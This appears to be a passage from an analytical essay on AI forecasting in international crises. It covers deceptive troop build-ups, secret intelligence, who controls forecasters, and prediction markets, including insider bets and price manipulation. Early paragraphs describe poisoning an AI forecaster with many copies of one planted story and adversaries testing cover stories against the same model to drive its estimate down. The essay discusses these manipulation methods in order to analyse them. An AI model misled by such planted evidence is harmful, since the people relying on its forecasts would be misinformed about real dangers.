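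A rival can make preparations for war look ordinary. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of Russia, which presented its build-up before the 2022 invasion as a training exercise. Suppose troops gather before 90 percent of invasions but in only 10 percent of quiet months. If the risk of invasion was 5 percent beforehand, a build-up raises it to 32 percent. If the rival holds so many exercises that troops gather in 60 percent of quiet months, a build-up raises it to only 7 percent. The forecaster reasons correctly in both cases, but a build-up is weaker evidence of invasion when exercises are common.

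Planted evidence is a more direct danger for an AI that reads the news. Suppose a false story about progress in peace talks should lower the AI's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 45. If 20 outlets repeat the story and the AI mistakes them for independent reports, its estimate falls below 3 percent. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider detecting hidden or poisoned data a critical technical challenge. An AI might trace all 20 reports to the same source faster than a person could, but its builders would have to design it to do so.

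A rival that can use the same forecaster could practise deceiving it by entering different versions of a cover story and choosing the one that produces the lowest probability of attack. Evidence that takes a lot of money or effort to fake, such as the call-up of reserves, should be harder to manipulate this way, so a good forecaster would give it more weight than speeches or leaked documents.

An honest published forecast can become less accurate once the rival reads it. Suppose a rival would attack with 90 percent probability if nobody expected it, but each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by 0.8 points because the target prepares. A published forecast of 90 percent would reduce the true chance to 18 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent would be accurate after publication, since 90 − 0.8 × 50 = 50. Even a forecaster who knew the rival's intentions very well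 could not publish anything more informative. If the rival chose at random, the accuracy of even a secret forecast would be similarly limited.

### What secret intelligence could add

Most tests of AI forecasters use public information, but governments also have satellites, intercepted messages and spies. For some questions, this evidence could improve forecasts more than better reasoning would. If intercepted orders settled 40 percent of the questions that a market put at 50 percent, and revealed nothing about the rest, the average forecast for events that happen would rise to 70 percent. That is higher than the 62 percent in Alexander's most generous estimate for an AI with better reasoning.

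Secret evidence has limits too. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that even very good classified information leaves a leader's intentions hard to determine. A spy may be working for the other side. Intelligence agencies also keep much of their evidence in separate systems, as they did before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when legal and cultural barriers slowed the sharing of warnings. An AI could combine this evidence only if agencies gave it access, and a single system with access to everything would be a valuable target for spies.

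Stolen plans may show what an attacker intends, but often no secret document can show whether the plans will work. Western intelligence foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for example, but Ukraine's resistance still surprised most outside observers.

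## Who holds the forecasts, and what markets reveal

One government could forecast better than another if it had better secret intelligence, better models, more computing power or more data about ordinary people. How evenly these advantages are spread among governments may matter as much as how accurate the best forecaster is, because in many of the earlier examples the danger came from a forecast that only one side had.

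### One leader, a few rivals or everyone

In the most unequal case, one government has by far the best forecaster. That government could use it to run profitable businesses, notice threats early and solve technical problems before anyone else, then use the gains to stay ahead. Wars might be rare, because other governments would usually give way. But the leading government would settle many disputes in private, and the public might know little about what was happening.

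If a few great powers had equally good forecasters, they would compete for data, including data about their own citizens. Each might build a regional network in which its allies pooled information and military intelligence. It might also threaten to exclude small states that rejected its standards. Governments in the same network would learn to trust each other but remain suspicious of outsiders. Even so, rivals might find it easier to cooperate on problems such as climate change, where their interests clearly overlap.

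If everyone had good forecasts, voters could ask how a tariff or a war would affect their own incomes. Governments might rely less on lasting alliances and more on flexible agreements open to any state, and small states might attract trade and investment by making themselves predictable. The transition could be turbulent, especially in divided democracies, and would-be aggressors would find it easier to identify weak neighbours.

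The best forecaster may also belong to a company. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) is uneasy about very accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. A company that sold forecasts to both sides in a crisis would learn what each side was worried about.

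### How evenly AI forecasting is spread

The third case looks closest to the truth for public questions. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale on which top professionals score about 36, so a three-month lag would put a model less than 3 points behind.

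Specialised forecasters have a six-month lead over ordinary models, which can more than make up for open models' lag behind closed ones. A government with skilled engineers and an open model might therefore forecast better than a rival that simply questioned the best closed model. But Raschka's estimate of the lag is based on general benchmarks, not forecasting tests, and it leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

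Open models also let governments keep their questions private. A ministry that asked a foreign company's forecaster a hundred questions about one island would reveal its interest in that island.

Governments differ much more in how much secret intelligence they can give a forecaster, and few have much. Small states may therefore soon predict elections and oil prices about as well as great powers do, but still be worse at predicting whether a rival's cabinet is about to order an attack.

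Little is known about which AI forecasting systems governments already use, beyond the reported tests by Rhombus Power and by contractors working with US special forces. A government with an unusually good forecaster would have strong reasons to hide it, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring.

Even a short lead in forecasting could matter. The Cuban missile crisis lasted only 13 days. A government that expected to lose its advantage within months might also be tempted to use it before then.

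### Would a government believe its rival's forecast?

Sharing forecasts would remove a one-sided advantage only if the other side believed them. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B would fight over an island, and B sends A a forecast that puts the chance at 90 percent. If B would send the same forecast when bluffing, A learns nothing and should stay at 30 percent. If B could always produce that forecast when it would fight, but only half the time when bluffing, A should raise its estimate to 46 percent.

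Governments sometimes believe warnings from rivals. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for CIA information that had helped Russia prevent a bombing in St Petersburg. But in March 2024, after the United States warned that extremists might attack large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, Putin dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The United States had little to gain from lying in either case. A forecast about a dispute between the two countries would be harder to believe.

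The superpowers have also exchanged warnings more formally. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. In the last days of 1999, Russian and American officers watched early-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. In 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. These arrangements covered missile launches, which each country could partly check with its own radars and satellites. Neither could use those to check a forecast of what the other's president would decide.

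Rivals could avoid some of this distrust by running the same open model on the same public documents. Each could rerun the forecast on its own computers to confirm that the other had not altered it. But the forecast would include no secret evidence, so each side would suspect the other of having a better forecast.

Alexander expects that AIs from different countries may disagree because governments or training data bias them. Prediction markets could help settle such disagreements. The most accurate AI should win the others' money, and anyone can read the market price without having to trust a particular AI.

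### How trading makes a private forecast public

On a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if one country blockades another before July. If it costs 40 cents and a trader has a good forecast of 60 percent, each contract has an expected profit of 20 cents. As the trader buys, the price rises, and everyone else can see that somebody thinks a blockade has become more likely. The prices of oil, currencies and government bonds can carry the same kind of information less directly.

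The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that the market price cannot reveal everything forecasts contain as long as those forecasts cost something. If the price already reflected everything that any forecaster could discover, traders could learn the probability of a blockade by looking at the price, so nobody would pay for a forecast. But if nobody paid for forecasts, no information would enter the price. It would drift away from the true probability, and anyone who did pay for a forecast could make money.

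Grossman and Stiglitz's solution depends on people who trade for other reasons, such as an airline protecting itself against a rise in oil prices. Other traders cannot tell whether a price rose because of a good forecast or because the airline was buying, so those who pay for forecasts keep part of their advantage. More traders buy forecasts until the extra profit only just covers the cost. At that point, in their model,

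uncertainty with the price alone ÷ uncertainty with the forecast = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty is measured as variance, c is the cost of a forecast and a is how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, traders who see only the price face 22 percent more uncertainty than those who bought the forecast. If AI makes forecasts ten times cheaper, the difference falls to 2 percent.

Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make market prices a good public summary of what AI can work out from public evidence. Prices should reflect secret evidence less well, because few people have it and trading on it may be a crime.

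The number of traders who hold the same forecast also matters. Albert Kyle's 1985 model describes a trader with private information who hides among people trading for other reasons. The table uses a standard extension of the model in which several traders know the same thing and compete in one round of trading.

| Traders with the same information | Uncertainty removed by the price | Profit of each (one alone = 100) | Combined profit |
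|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 67% | 47 | 94 |
| 10 | 91% | 6 | 57 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.2 | 20 |

A single informed trader limits their trades to avoid moving the price too far, so half of the uncertainty remains. With ten such traders, each tries to profit before the others do, and almost everything they know becomes public. If many firms have similar AI forecasters, prices should soon reflect their forecasts. If only one firm or government has a much better forecaster, prices will reveal less of what that owner knows, and nothing if the owner does not trade.

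### What AI traders have earned

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which would mean doubling the money about every two weeks. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems had entered the market.

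These profits may come more from speed than from superior accuracy. Good human forecasters can also beat prediction markets, but they may spend hours finding and researching one mispriced contract, and can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can find, research and bet on mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets a week.

A second claim, about the stock market, comes from FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, which describes forecasts made in August 2025 for every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. FutureSearch built a portfolio that bet on the shares it judged most undervalued and against those it judged most overvalued. By May 2026, the portfolio had an annualised return 21 percent higher than its exposure to the market would explain. The analysis cost at least $10,000, and FutureSearch estimates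 that human experts would have needed at least 1,000 hours to do the same work.

This was a paper portfolio, so the company risked no money and its trades could not move prices against it. A portfolio chosen without skill would match the reported nine-month ratio of return to risk only about once in 270 attempts. But many companies are trying, and the lucky ones have more reason to publish their results.

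Older trading systems have become less profitable. *Profitability of machine learning models* (2026) reports that the best models earned abnormal returns of up to 24 percent a year in 1970–1987 but only 9 percent in 1988–2024, before transaction costs. The decline is consistent with markets adapting as traders learn, though other changes could also have contributed. Large, lasting profits from an AI would be evidence that someone could forecast better than the rest of the market. If those profits vanished, it could mean either that the AI never had real skill or that everyone now has the same skill.

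### Do markets foresee wars?

Markets have a poor record of predicting war. *Market Anticipations of Conflict Onsets* (2017), by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought war was before conflicts between 1816 and 2007. It found that investors tended to underestimate the risk, were surprised when fighting began, and had not improved over two centuries. The historian Niall Ferguson has shown that bond prices in London hardly reflected the danger in 1914 until late July, about a month after the assassination in Sarajevo.

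Investors may have been better at judging crises than the wars that surprised them suggest. Suppose 100 crises would lead to war if nobody expected it, and investors foresee half of those wars. If leaders who see the warning in market prices settle 40 of those 50 crises, 60 wars remain, and 50 of them surprise investors. Someone who studied only those 60 wars would conclude that investors usually fail to foresee war.

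Bond prices are also an imprecise measure of the risk of war. A 2 percent fall could mean a 10 percent chance of a war that would cut the bond's value by a fifth, or a 4 percent chance of one that would halve it. Prediction markets avoid this problem because traders bet directly on whether an event will happen.

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing such a market, the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people bet small sums on political and military events in the Middle East. In July two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began, so it provided no evidence about whether such a market could predict wars.

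Private companies have since built much larger markets. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that monthly trading on the two leading platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $1.8 billion in April 2025 to $23.8 billion a year later.

### Bets on secret operations

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, a soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid had opened a Polymarket account eight days earlier. Prosecutors allege that the soldier bet about $33,000 on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, and made a profit of about $410,000. Returns this large imply that the market probability of these events was roughly 7 percent when the soldier bet.

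The soldier has pleaded not guilty and argues that the trades were not criminal. Prosecutors call them ordinary insider trading (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). The trial was due to open on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

Oyer describes two other cases. In June 2025 more than a dozen accounts made over $600,000 by betting on a surprise attack on Iran hours before it happened. In April 2026 seven accounts made $1.4 million by betting that a ceasefire between the United States and Iran was hours away. Good timing does not prove that these traders had secret information. With so many people betting, some will be lucky, and a good AI forecaster might find an underpriced contract from public evidence alone.

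### Prices that expose or mislead

A well-informed bet could warn the target of an operation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an American raid this week, and suppose large bets from new accounts appear before half of all raids but in only 2 percent of other weeks. If such a bet appears, the government should raise its estimate to 57 percent, and its leader could sleep somewhere else. An AI forecaster that includes market prices in its evidence would pass the warning on to its users, even if none of them were watching that market.

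The warning is weaker when such bets are common. If gamblers and AI traders place similar bets in 20 percent of ordinary weeks, the estimate should rise only to 12 percent. A state planning a raid could therefore hide it by placing decoy bets in quiet weeks.

A government could also frighten a rival by driving up the market price of a contract on an attack. To raise the price from 5 cents to 30, it might have to buy 2 million contracts at an average of 17.5 cents each. If no attack came, it would lose $350,000, which is less than many cruise missiles cost.

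Other traders would normally correct the price. If the true probability of an attack is 5 percent, selling a contract at 30 cents has an expected profit of 25 cents. But a trader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the mysterious buyer knows an attack is coming should put the probability at 24 percent. The expected profit then falls to 6 cents, which may not be worth the risk. Publicity about real insiders could therefore make markets easier to manipulate.

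Gamblers can also try to change what counts as the outcome. Alexander mentions cases in which gamblers threatened journalists to make them suppress information that would have lost the gamblers a bet. Contracts may be especially hard to settle fairly in war, when reliable reports are scarce. More seriously, an official or commander who had bet on an attack would have a financial reason to want one.

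### The legal response

In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, proposed new rules for contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. According to Oyer, it argued that leaks, harm to national security and bad incentives "overwhelm any potential informational utility". The commission approved a final rule on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency can review such contracts for 90 days and block those it finds contrary to the public interest.

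Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it harder for officials to bet in secret. The Senate has also voted to ban senators and their staff from prediction markets, according to the government watchdog group POGO (2026).

American regulators have less power over foreign platforms, and a House inquiry has been examining how well companies keep American users off their offshore sites. An official barred from betting on a war could instead trade oil or defence shares, though insider-trading laws may still apply. Removing war contracts would make one kind of leak less visible and less profitable, but would also eliminate a public forecast that rivals might have shared.

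### When investors flee a forecast

A public forecast of war can change a crisis by prompting investors to move their money. Suppose investors in a small country's bonds earn 5 percentage points a year more than they could safely earn elsewhere, but would lose half their money in a war. They would do better to sell once the annual risk of war exceeds about 9 percent. If a trusted AI forecaster raised its estimate from 5 to 12 percent, many would sell at once. The currency would fall, and the government would find it harder to borrow just when it most needed to pay for its defence.

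Whether this makes war more likely depends on which side investors leave. In the original bargaining example, A wins with probability 0.6, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and A will accept any share above 0.5. Suppose A already has 0.55. If investors leave B and its defences weaken, A's chance of winning might rise to 0.7. A would then want at least 0.6, and B would have to concede more or fight. If investors instead left A and this doubled its losses from war to 0.2, A would accept anything above 0.4.

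Capital flight can also help rivals judge each other's resolve. In 2001 Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued that a leader who keeps making threats while investors leave is showing resolve, because the threats are costing the country money. Accurate public forecasts would make this signal clearer. Investors would ignore a threat they knew was a bluff, so it would cost the country little money and convince nobody.

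Leaders sometimes play down a war forecast to keep money from leaving the country. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that warning the public earlier about Russia's invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month. If every investor had a good AI forecaster, a leader could not prevent these losses by staying silent. But citizens would have more time to leave dangerous areas. A false forecast could do the same economic damage, and in some cases the resulting weakness might invite the predicted attack.

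### Traders who use similar models

Alexander hopes that hundreds of AI agents betting on each question will reduce a market's error almost to the minimum possible. But errors that the agents share will remain, as they do with repeated runs of one system. If 100 forecasts are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average will typically be wrong by only 1 point if the errors are independent, but by about 7 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Many AI forecasters use the same few underlying models and read the same news, so their errors may well be correlated.

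Similar models could also make traders sell at the same time. In August 2007 several investment funds with similar computer-driven strategies suffered large losses within days, probably because one or more of them sold quickly and pushed down the prices of shares the others held. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets move together more closely.

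In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly because people could easily check that the report was false. A false report that a rival had decided to attack next week would take much longer to disprove, and a government might mistake the resulting fall in share prices for independent evidence that the report was true.
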